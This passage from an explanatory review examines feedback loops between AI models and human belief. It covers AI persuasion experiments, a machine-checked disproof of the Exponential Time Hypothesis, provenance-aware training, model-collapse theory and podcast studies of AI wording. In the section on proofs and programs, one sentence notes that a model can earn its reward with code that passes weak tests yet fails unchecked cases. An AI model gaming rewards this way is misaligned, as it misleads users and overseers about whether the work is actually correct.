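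These changes in political opinion also faded more than the changes in conspiracy belief. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. This may be because the conspiracy conversations corrected specific claims people had relied on, while the political ones gave arguments for one side of an issue and people would soon hear the other side.

### Proofs and programs as outside evidence

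In some fields, a model's answer can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion. Running a program shows whether it produces the required output, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. If developers reward a model for passing such tests, training can move its answers away from what people believe. Suppose 95% of the text about a conjecture treats it as true. A model trained only to predict text will learn to do the same, but a model rewarded for valid proofs can get the same reward for disproving the conjecture as for proving it.

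In October 2026, AI overturned a belief of this kind about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in theoretical computer science. A 3-SAT formula contains many conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and each requires at least one of its three possibilities to hold. The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as *n* grows.

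The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that no method could avoid this kind of growth. Formally, it stated that for some fixed number *c* above 0, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time is, apart from less important factors, at most

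2^(*Kn* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *K* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for large enough *n* the exponent falls below *cn*, however small *c* is. This refutes the hypothesis.

The announcement came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards, and two human researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler ones. Within days, Fortnow was treating the hypothesis as disproved, though he had not checked the proof himself. The Lean proof let experts change their minds without having to trust the model that found it.

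The belief had less support than its wide use suggested. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on two similar conjectures, that two other common problems can't be solved much faster than by known methods. People believed these conjectures mainly because many had looked for faster methods and failed, which the notes described as worth knowing but not mathematical evidence. Such failures are also less independent than they look if the researchers learned the same techniques. An AI system that searches differently can then succeed where all of them failed.

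This case nearly meets all four conditions for correction. The proof checker provided outside evidence and a reason to trust the result, the result's origin was clear, and the model did not share the experts' blind spot. Later models could then learn from the simpler human proofs, which were clearer than the original.

Outside tests have limits even in mathematics. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. The new algorithm also has little practical use, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the methods software already uses for such problems. A test also corrects nothing until somebody finds an answer that passes it. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's large release of mathematical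 results earlier that month covered under 10% of the problems it had given its AI. Tests for ordinary programs may be weak, so a model can earn its reward with code that fails in cases nobody thought to check.

### Moral, political and historical questions

Many disputes that look political are partly about facts. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Having an AI check the specific claims each person made reduced their confidence in those claims more than having an unrelated conversation or simply being told the claim was wrong. Arguments tailored to people's values worked about as well as arguments tailored to information. Belief fell most among those who had been most certain of fraud.

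The model had plenty of evidence to use about the 2020 election, but recent events often lack it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) repeated the conspiracy experiment within days of two shootings in the United States: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points more than after an unrelated conversation, roughly half the effect of the 2024 experiments on older theories. A list of the known facts reduced belief less than discussing the conspiracy theory with the model did.

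Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence than it had with older conspiracy theories and more on advice to be cautious. People became less sure of a conspiracy but trusted the official explanation no more than before. That is a reasonable result when the truth is still unclear, and it shows that a model can reduce overconfidence even when it can't yet supply the right answer.

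Evidence for a wider effect was mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had discussed their conspiracy theory with the AI were less suspicious about a second assassination attempt. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a later church attack, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

Historical questions fall somewhere between questions about elections and questions about ethics. Archives can show that a letter is a forgery or that an order came later than people thought, and this evidence doesn't depend on what chatbots or their users believe. But how much blame each country deserves for the First World War depends on judgement as well as evidence. A model can help people find the letters, but it can't be rewarded for reaching the right verdict, because no test can establish which verdict is right.

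Moral beliefs are even harder to test. A model can correct someone who supports the death penalty only because of a mistaken figure about crime, but it cannot check by experiment how much weight to give punishment or mercy. Hackenburg and his co-authors could measure how far opinions on 707 issues moved and whether the supporting claims were accurate, but not whether people ended up with better opinions. Human ratings could substitute for a test, but the raters are part of the loop. If a chatbot had learned from a society in which nearly everyone accepted slavery, raters from that society would have approved of its defence of slavery.

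Moral views can still improve without a test. People may notice that their principles conflict, or learn how a practice harms others, and a model could help with both. But noticing a conflict doesn't show which principle to give up, and testimony from the people harmed helps only if it reaches the model and isn't outweighed by more common views. On these questions, the view that the loop can correct error depends much more on keeping human sources varied and independent.

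### Counting evidence instead of reports

Models could correct errors better if they counted distinct pieces of evidence rather than reports. Suppose a laboratory that is right 80% of the time reports that a water sample is contaminated. If the chance of contamination was 50% beforehand, it is now 80%. If eight websites repeat the report, the chance is still 80%. A reader who treated all nine reports as independent would put it above 99.999%.

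*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, by Tianyi Huang and four co-authors, tests whether training can prevent this mistake. The researchers wrote thousands of sets of short reports about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve is open. Each report stated whether it contained a new observation or passed on an earlier one, and the prompt gave each source's record of right and wrong measurements. From this, the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a perfectly rational reader would assign to each answer.

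The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in two ways. Task-only training gave each model sets of reports with the correct probabilities. The new method added comparisons between related sets. It penalised the model for giving different answers to sets that contained the same evidence, and for changing its answer by the wrong amount when a new observation arrived, however many repetitions had come before.

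The researchers measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. After eight relays that added no evidence, the task-only version of Qwen had drifted by 1.01 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into about 73%. With the new method, the drift was 0.09, enough to turn 50% into about 52%. Compared with task-only training, the method reduced drift by 89–91% across both models and reduced the error in responding to new evidence by 41–44%.

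A model could avoid drift by ignoring everything new, so the researchers compared pairs of reports that had the same author and stated result but differed in whether the observation was new. The task-only models hardly distinguished them, scoring 0.03 and 0.07 on a measure where 1 means that a model responds to the difference exactly as much as it should. The models with the new training scored 0.78 and 0.77.

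The researchers also simulated a feedback loop in which simulated people trusted a model more when it was more confident, and repeated its reports more often the more they trusted it. After three rounds, the new training had reduced three measures of error by 65–77% in Qwen and 79–91% in Phi. The simulated people followed a fixed formula, so the results show how the models handle repetition, not how real users would behave.

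The benchmark uses yes-or-no questions, but real questions often have many possible answers. It also doesn't test reports that mix a copied claim with a little new evidence or reinterpret what they copy, which are common in practice. The researchers measured the models' preference for "yes" over "no" and did not ask them to write an answer, so the training might not carry over to ordinary conversation. The training also had mixed results when the numbers in the problem lay outside the range the models were trained on. The models then responded to new evidence more accurately, but their overall probabilities were further from the correct ones.

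The bigger gap is that the researchers supplied the provenance themselves and assumed it was correct. On the web, a blogger who learned about a vitamin from a chatbot rarely mentions the source and may have forgotten it. Someone trying to mislead a model could also label copied claims as new observations, and a model trained to trust those labels might be easier to fool. Before this kind of training could protect a belief loop from error, somebody would have to trace where the claims in ordinary text came from.

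### Whether corrections reach later models

The whole loop can correct errors only if improvements in human knowledge reach later models. Fact-checks and encyclopedia edits could reach them through pretraining, and users' ratings of wrong answers could reach them through preference data. But there is little direct evidence of how well either route works. Researchers have published far more on whether AI can correct people than on whether people's corrections change later models.

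Some cases suggest that corrections reach AI output slowly or not at all. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant and described it as peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it nine years earlier, in April 2017. The study has 94 citations, 19 of them from after the retraction. This was one question to one chatbot, and it is unclear whether the answer came from training or from a search.

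A retraction usually appears in one or two places, while the claim it withdraws remains in every paper that cited it. This puts the retraction at a disadvantage when a model learns from frequency, because the training data will contain the claim far more often. User ratings can also miss errors, because people can mark an error only if they recognise it, and those who learned about soy from the chatbot probably won't.

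Developers can correct errors, as OpenAI did when its models mentioned goblins too often and it filtered goblin references out of the training data, but somebody first has to notice the problem and find the examples. Live search can let a chatbot use a new fact-check the day it is published, but it doesn't change the trained model.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis offers an unusually clean way to measure return. Researchers know when the correction appeared, and 27 years of earlier papers treat the hypothesis as a working assumption. With search turned off, they could ask successive models whether a result that depends on the hypothesis still has good support. If later models keep relying on it, the earlier papers are influencing their answers more than the proof is.

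## The view that new data and outside evidence keep the loop weak

On this view, belief loops exist, but so much other information enters at every stage that little of a model's bias remains after one full loop. Suppose people take 30% of their opinion of a vitamin from a chatbot, and 40% of that influence remains when they write about the vitamin a month later, roughly what Hackenburg and his co-authors found for political persuasion. Uptake is then 0.12. If half of the next model's text about vitamins predates chatbots, and half of the rest comes from people who never asked one, return is 0.25. The loop gain is 0.03, so by the formula *d* / (1 − *ab*) the error settles only 3% above what training alone would produce. If the influence didn't fade, as with the conspiracy conversations, the figure would be about 8%. These numbers are invented, apart from the 40%, but the gain is a product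 of several fractions, so it will be small unless most of them are large.

### Other sources, filters and rival models

Developers choose what to train on. They can drop poor pages, give good sources more weight and pay people to write new examples. But filters catch nonsense more easily than plausible errors, such as a chatbot's fluent overstatement about a vitamin. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that trap web crawlers in mazes of machine-made gibberish. Only 3% of the archived maze pages ended up in FineWeb, a public training set. One of them describes "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it 98.5% likely to be English.

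Competition may also weaken the loop, because rival models' errors partly cancel out if those errors are unrelated. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes variety among models as this kind of protection. But *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that when many people use the same few models, the wording they pick up is correlated because it comes from the same sources. The studies that Peter and colleagues cite also suggest that rival models are becoming more alike.

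Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on how far a bias can grow. In each round, a training set gains *m* new examples from people and *k* labelled by the current model. If training never makes a model more than δ more biased than its data, the bias that builds up can never exceed

δ(*m* + *k*) / *m*

however many rounds there are. With four human examples for every one from the model, the limit is 1.25δ. With one human example for every nine, it is 10δ. This is the loop formula again, with the model's share of new data as the gain.

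The size of δ depends on how a model chooses its answers. Suppose a set of photographs shows two nurses for every doctor, with nothing to tell them apart. A model that labels everyone a nurse is right as often as possible, but its labels push the next training set further towards nurses. Labelling people at random, with a two-thirds chance of "nurse", leaves the balance as it was. In Taori and Hashimoto's tests on text, toxic and repetitive output grew much less when models picked words at random according to their probabilities than when they searched for the most probable continuation. Post-training that pushes a chatbot towards the majority's favourite answer probably makes δ larger.

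### Training on the last model's output

The limit gives no protection if people add nothing new. Early research on model collapse mostly examined an even harsher case, in which each model learns only from the output of the model before it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. The paper traces collapse to three sources of error: samples are finite, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training is imperfect.

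Finite samples are enough to cause collapse on their own. Suppose a model has to learn the heights of adults, which average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, or a variance of 100. It fits a bell curve to 100 people by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. The next model fits a curve to 100 heights drawn from the first curve, and so on. A maximum-likelihood fit measures spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. It therefore finds, on average, only 99/100 of the variance. After *n* generations the expected variance is

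100 × 0.99ⁿ

which is about 61 after 50 generations. The centre of the curve has also drifted by then, typically by about 6 cm. Most runs do worse than the expected variance suggests, because a few runs with a wide spread pull the average up. In the median run, about 36% of the variance is left.

The theorem in the *Nature* paper uses a corrected variance estimate, which divides by 99 instead of 100, so the expected variance doesn't fall. The variance still shrinks to zero in the long run with probability 1, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance.

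Collapse is slower when the sample is larger. With 100 million heights instead of 100, fifty generations would remove about 0.00005% of the expected variance. Rare content is much more vulnerable, because even a huge data set contains few examples of it. If a model's generated text would mention a rare disease three times on average, there is about a 5% chance that it won't mention the disease at all, in which case a successor trained only on that text can't learn about it.

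Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, generated a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, started at 34. It rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10%. In one example from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits of different colours. The procedure probably exaggerated the loss of variety because it searched for highly probable continuations, which also made Taori and Hashimoto's models less stable.

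### Keeping the old data

Developers keep old web data when they release a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models trained on data that were replaced in each generation with models trained on data that accumulated.

Their mathematical version uses linear regression, which estimates the weights *w* that connect *v* inputs to an output. The first model learns from *T* real examples with random noise of variance σ². It then labels *T* more examples, with fresh noise, for the next model. Let *e*ₙ be the error that the noise in batch *n* would cause by itself. If each batch replaces the last, a model inherits its predecessor's error and adds its own:

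*w*ₙ = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ

If the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/*n* of the data, so its noise has 1/*n* of the effect:

*w*ₙ = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ / *n*

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. When data are replaced, the expected squared error is

σ²*v* / (*T* − *v* − 1) × *n*

When they accumulate, it is

σ²*v* / (*T* − *v* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many generations there are. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. Its middle column covers data sets that grow as fast as the accumulated ones but contain only the latest model's output.

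| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained these models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Prediction error rose when they replaced the stories with the models' own output, and held steady or fell when they added that output to the stories. In a model that generated faces, adding the output to the earlier data slowed the damage but did not stop it, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

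A bounded error can still be large enough to matter. By the fiftieth generation, the regression model has 50 times as much data as the first-generation model but is less accurate. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on all the accumulated data can do worse than one trained only on the real data.

The bound covers random noise, which pushes a model in a different direction each time, whereas a belief loop may carry a bias that always points the same way. A short calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows the difference. Suppose each model leans δ further than its training data in the same direction, and no new human text arrives. With equal batches that accumulate, the bias of model *n* is

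δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

The bias reaches 4.5δ at the fiftieth model and never stops growing, though very slowly, because old text only slows a bias of this kind. Stopping it takes new human text. If people write half of each new batch, free of the bias, Taori and Hashimoto's limit on it is 2δ.

### Disagreement about what counts as collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict the result on accumulation, since they conclude that 1% synthetic data can be enough for collapse. They also analysed linear regression, but with one round of training on a mixture. If a share *p* of the *N* examples is synthetic, and *c*² measures how far the synthetic examples are from the truth, the error for large *N* is about

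σ²*v* / *N* + *p*²*c*²

More data shrink the first term but not the second, so enlarging the training set with the same mixture eventually stops helping. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse. When AI text makes up 1% of the training data, though, the second term is only 0.0001*c*². If that text overrates a vitamin by 10 points, the average is off by 0.1 points. If *c*² equals σ², the second term matches the first, which comes from ordinary noise, only once there are 10,000 examples for every input.

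In tests on GPT-2, moderate amounts of generated stories slowed the improvement that came from more data, and the researchers expected that improvement to level off eventually. In their theory, giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't remove the floor on error unless the weight falls almost to zero.

Both results can be true because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it ever falls as low as it would with human data alone. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's team disagreed because it had stopped rising.

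Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add new data and improve their filters. The leading laboratories already hold large collections of text from before chatbots. The researchers calculate that, in the simplest mathematical model, developers could train trillions of models on all public text before noticing the start of total collapse, where only one possible output is left. They still expect models to lose some rare content, but don't know how much or how quickly. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation study, so their paper is not an independent check on it.

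### Fresh human text without labels

Developers can't reliably separate human text from generated text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, asked whether new human data still help when nobody labels them. They went back to the bell curve and kept all earlier samples. In each round, they drew some new samples from the true curve and the rest from the latest model. If α is the generated share of a round's new samples, the fitted curve approaches the truth exactly when the sum over all rounds of

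(1 − α) × (new samples / all samples so far, including the new ones)

grows without limit. Any fixed human share above zero meets this condition. If rounds are of equal size, even a dwindling share can meet it, provided it dwindles slowly enough. A human share of 1/ln(*t* + 2) in round *t* works, and one of 1/√*t* doesn't.

The time this takes is less reassuring. Once most new data are generated, the amount needed to make further progress rises steeply.

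| Generated share of new data | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

An image generator behaved mostly as the theory predicts, except that with a large generated share it stopped improving after a while.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also concludes that a relatively small amount of high-quality human data keeps repeated training stable for models that predict the next word. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), however, found that errors built up when 10% of each round's data was fresh. Each round in that study used only fresh samples and the current model's output, so there was no archive of earlier data to keep the models stable.

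### When people are no longer independent

These proofs assume that the models don't influence new human data. Turgeman and Tirer draw human samples from the same true curve in every round, and Taori and Hashimoto assume that people keep labelling photographs as they did before any model existed. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno dispute that assumption, arguing that cleaning a corpus can't restore the independence of people whom AI has already influenced.

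Extending Taori and Hashimoto's limit gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If people write a share *h* of new text and take on a share *a* of the model's bias, the limit becomes

δ / (*h*(1 − *a*))

With *h* at 0.8 and no uptake, the limit is 1.25δ. If *a* rises to 0.3, the limit rises to 1.79δ. A filter that removed every generated page would raise *h* to 1, but with *a* still at 0.3, the limit would fall only to 1.43δ.

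Old archives can lower the limit further, but only for old subjects. If half of a model's training text about vitamins always comes from before chatbots, the limit falls from 1.43δ to 1.18δ. Archives also preserve the mistakes and prejudices of their time, and they include the 1950s papers behind "vegetative electron microscopy".

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that there isn't enough evidence to tell how many people delegate decisions to AI, and they don't claim that people have already lost their independence. They say reliance varies with age, education, profession and culture. They expect people's decisions to become most alike where a few similar models dominate and people have little other advice. Loop gain may therefore be low for a patient who also sees a doctor and much higher for one who can't afford to.

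The supply of new knowledge may also depend on the models. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, a model goes out of date when too few people find things out for themselves, which gives some people a reason to start doing so again. This self-correction supports the weak-loop view, but it only works if people notice that the model is out of date. It also requires twice as many people to keep finding things out when models write half of the training text as when they write none of it.

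Research on model collapse indicates that models are unlikely to decay into nonsense as long as developers keep old data and people keep writing. It is much weaker evidence about a slant that people have already absorbed, because its proofs assume there is no such slant. How much the slant matters depends on how much of it people adopt, which the proofs don't measure.

### Small biases and large audiences

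A low gain stops a bias from growing much, but the original bias can still do harm if it reaches enough people. When a million people make unrelated errors of about 10 points, the errors nearly cancel, leaving the average off by about 0.01 points. A chatbot that moves everyone by 0.1 points in the same direction shifts the average ten times as far, although no individual would notice the change. In an election with 50 million voters, winning over one in 500 would add 100,000 votes to one side.

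At a gain of 0.03, the loop would add only 3% to such a bias, so nearly all the harm would come from the model's own slant. Removing AI-influenced text from the training data would then help very little, but correcting the model's answers would help a great deal.

### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can't use the amount of AI text on the web to work out how strongly AI output feeds back into models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes that the consequences for model collapse depend on how developers weight that text in training. To show that the feedback is weak, a developer would have to publish, for each subject, how much weight its training gave to text from before chatbots, later human text and AI-generated text. The breakdown by subject matters because a large archive of older text about vitamins doesn't reduce feedback on last month's election.

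The developer would also have to report how often its filters miss generated text, including text that people edited with AI. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse offered no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. For preference data, the developer would have to report whether raters used AI while they worked, and whether regular chatbot users preferred different answers from people who rarely use chatbots.

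Even complete figures of this kind would describe what went into a model, not how strongly the model responded to it. A developer could measure the response by training two small models on data with only one difference. In one set, the recent human-written text about a harmless question would lean 10 points further in one direction. If the models' answers then differ by 2 points, return on that question is about 0.2. The developer would have to repeat the test after post-training with real raters, whose preferences could bring a bias back, and on new subjects, where there is no older text to dilute the bias.

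## Do people adopt the wording of AI systems?

Writing is poor evidence that people have adopted AI wording, because a writer can paste in a ChatGPT paragraph containing "delve" without making the word their own. People speaking without a script have to come up with each word themselves, so if "delve" becomes more common in unscripted speech, it has probably entered their vocabulary.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, counted words in more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three machine-learning conferences. Eight words typical of ChatGPT's output, including "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both, but the increase was smaller in the talks. The increase in the talks may still overstate how much speakers adopted the wording themselves, since some may have prepared their talks with AI.

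### The podcast study

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses podcast conversations to avoid this problem. The July 2026 version greatly extends the 2024 preprint, with more episodes and a stricter test for spontaneous speech.

They first measured which words ChatGPT favours. They took texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed and asked GPT models to polish, improve or clarify them. If *p* is the share of original texts that contain a word and *q* is the share of edited texts that do, the word's score is

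ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A word's score measures how much more common editing made it, with 0 meaning no change. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4. When GPT-3.5 edited preprint abstracts, it multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. An increase that large would take a word from one in 1,000 abstracts to more than one in four.

The researchers then screened 1.4 million podcast episodes. Software checked a ten-minute slice of each for at least two speakers and four exchanges, and a classifier trained on human ratings used the audio to identify spontaneous talk. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. *Role Reversals*, a Communications of the ACM article on the earlier version of the study, reported that AI-typical words were spreading even on religious podcasts. The new version leaves out religious podcasts because only 16% of those collected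 contained real dialogue.

The same speech-recognition program transcribed every episode, because a change in software can look like a change in speech. YouTube's own transcripts, for example, show a rise in "um" from about May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription software.

To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, the researchers used a synthetic control, a comparison series built from words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since a word like "explore" might become rarer as "delve" replaced it. From the rest, they picked the 100 words whose use had changed most similarly over the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and weighted them so that their average tracked "delve" as closely as possible up to the release. For example, if this average predicts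 that 100 episodes would contain "delve" and 144 do, its use is 44% above the control.

The average gap in science and technology podcasts 13–18 months after the release had a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The results were weaker elsewhere.

| Podcast category | "Delve" against its control, months 13–18 | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
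| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in education podcasts narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and the use of "delve" fell slightly in sports podcasts. This pattern makes sense if people who follow science and technology see the most AI text. Because of it, the study gives only weak evidence of a rise in podcasts generally.

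The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some scripted episodes probably remained. If a tenth of the episodes were scripted, "delve" would have to become more than five times as common in them for them alone to produce a 44% rise. AI-written scripts could therefore explain part of the rise, but would have to be very common to explain all of it.

### Placebo tests and other words

Words also gain and lose popularity for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers ran two kinds of placebo test. In the first, they treated each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT favoured it and built a control for it. After ChatGPT's release, none diverged from its control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how closely the control had matched the word before the release. That gives a *p*-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebos.

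The second test measured whether use of the 36 words in the top 1% of scores sped up, relative to their controls, after ChatGPT's real release date and after false ones. For 28 false dates whose following 18 months ended before the launch, the average change was close to zero. It became clearly positive only when those 18 months included time after the launch. ChatGPT may have learned to favour words that were already becoming popular, but if that were the whole explanation, their use in speech should have sped up before the launch too.

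After the launch, growth in use sped up for 28 of the 36 words, clearly so for 13, and slowed for eight, clearly so for two. The median word peaked about 50% above its control, but a peak is a poor guide to a word's usual level. The average change in trend amounts to only about 11% extra use after 18 months, so "delve" was an unusually strong case. The effect was even smaller for words with lower scores.

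Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in podcasts. But in scientific writing, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that 199 of 14,484 words declined after 2022, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen". An AI editor replaces one word with another, whereas people who pick up a new word from AI apparently keep using their old ones too.

The comparison words are the weakest part of the design, because ChatGPT may also have changed how often people say them. The gap would then measure only how much more the use of a favoured word rose than the use of a comparison word, not the full effect of ChatGPT on either.

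### A smaller study of podcasts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, comparing episodes from before 2022 with later ones. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. Overall use of the 20 words rose by roughly 23%, while use of a set of synonyms hardly changed.

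Use of "delve" rose by 47% in the smaller study, almost the same as the 44% rise that Yakura and colleagues found. The 47% rise was not statistically significant because the study contained only about 30 uses of the word before 2022 and 50 after.

Anderson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the changes. Some have other explanations. "Align", for example, may have become more common because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's show also grew from about 21% of the earlier words to 31% of the later ones, so the habits of one host and his guests could have affected the totals. The synthetic-control study is less exposed to this problem, because it counts episodes instead of words and removing the podcasts that used "delve" most often barely changed its result.

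### A picture game with a chatbot

Podcast data can't show who used ChatGPT, or whether a speaker learned "delve" from a chatbot, an AI-edited article or another podcaster. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 496 participants.

Each participant played 12 rounds of a game with a chatbot. In each round, the chatbot described one of six pictures in writing, and the participant guessed which one it was and then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". Each participant saw a randomly chosen word from each pair, so existing habits cannot explain the results.

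During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. When they described new pictures aloud afterward, with no chatbot present, they still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When the researchers later asked which word they preferred, participants chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants, or 3%, had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

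This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's choice of words for at least a few minutes, but the conditions favoured the effect. The two words in a pair meant nearly the same thing, so participants could switch with little change in meaning, and they had practised saying the chatbot's words aloud in earlier rounds. They also addressed their final descriptions to an imagined future player of the same game, which gave them a reason to keep its vocabulary. The smaller effect on stated preference may be closer to what would carry over into ordinary life.

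Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to those in studies of human conversation, but their experiment had no human partner for comparison. Blevins (2026) made that comparison in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, using real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and two collections of conversations between people. Blevins measured how much more likely a participant was to use a word just after their partner had used it. For common nouns, the increase averaged 14 percentage points when people wrote to ChatGPT, and 10 to 13 points in the conversations between people. ChatGPT adapted much more to its users, with an increase of 44 points.

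People seem to copy a chatbot's wording about as readily as they copy each other's. Much of the wording a user gets back may be their own, since ChatGPT copies users so heavily. Blevins studied typed messages within single conversations, mostly a few turns long, so the result doesn't show what people remember afterwards.

In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) asked 78 university students of German to find differences between pictures by talking, once with a classmate and once with an AI voice. The AI talked more than the classmates did, which gave learners more language to reuse. But learners also copied its grammatical patterns more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for how much it said. People learning a language may be unusually ready to copy a fluent speaker, and their classmates were learners too.

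A chatbot can change a language even if it influences each person no more than a friend would, because it talks to far more people. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network in which one speaker always uses the same word. The word spreads much further when that speaker is connected to many others, and it reaches people who never talk to the speaker directly.

The experiment and the podcasts imply very different values for uptake, the *a* in the loop formula. In the experiment, switching the chatbot from one word to the other changed participants' later use by 35 percentage points, so uptake was about 0.35. In the podcasts, people increased their use of "delve" by less than half, while GPT-3.5 had multiplied the odds of the word appearing in abstracts it edited by 380, which roughly implies an uptake of 0.001. The true figure may be higher, because ChatGPT probably overuses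 "delve" less in conversation than when it edits abstracts. Still, close contact with a consistent chatbot has a much larger effect than the mixed and often indirect exposure of everyday life.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

In podcasts, "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then became rarer than its control. By then, the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released to free users in May 2024, multiplied the odds of "delve" in abstracts by about 40, compared with 380 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 uses the word less than people do.

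The timing of changes in scientific abstracts suggests that people changed their wording before the models did. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers had published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses and before GPT-4o came out. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. It is too common to arouse suspicion, and the paper that had singled it out had attracted much less attention.

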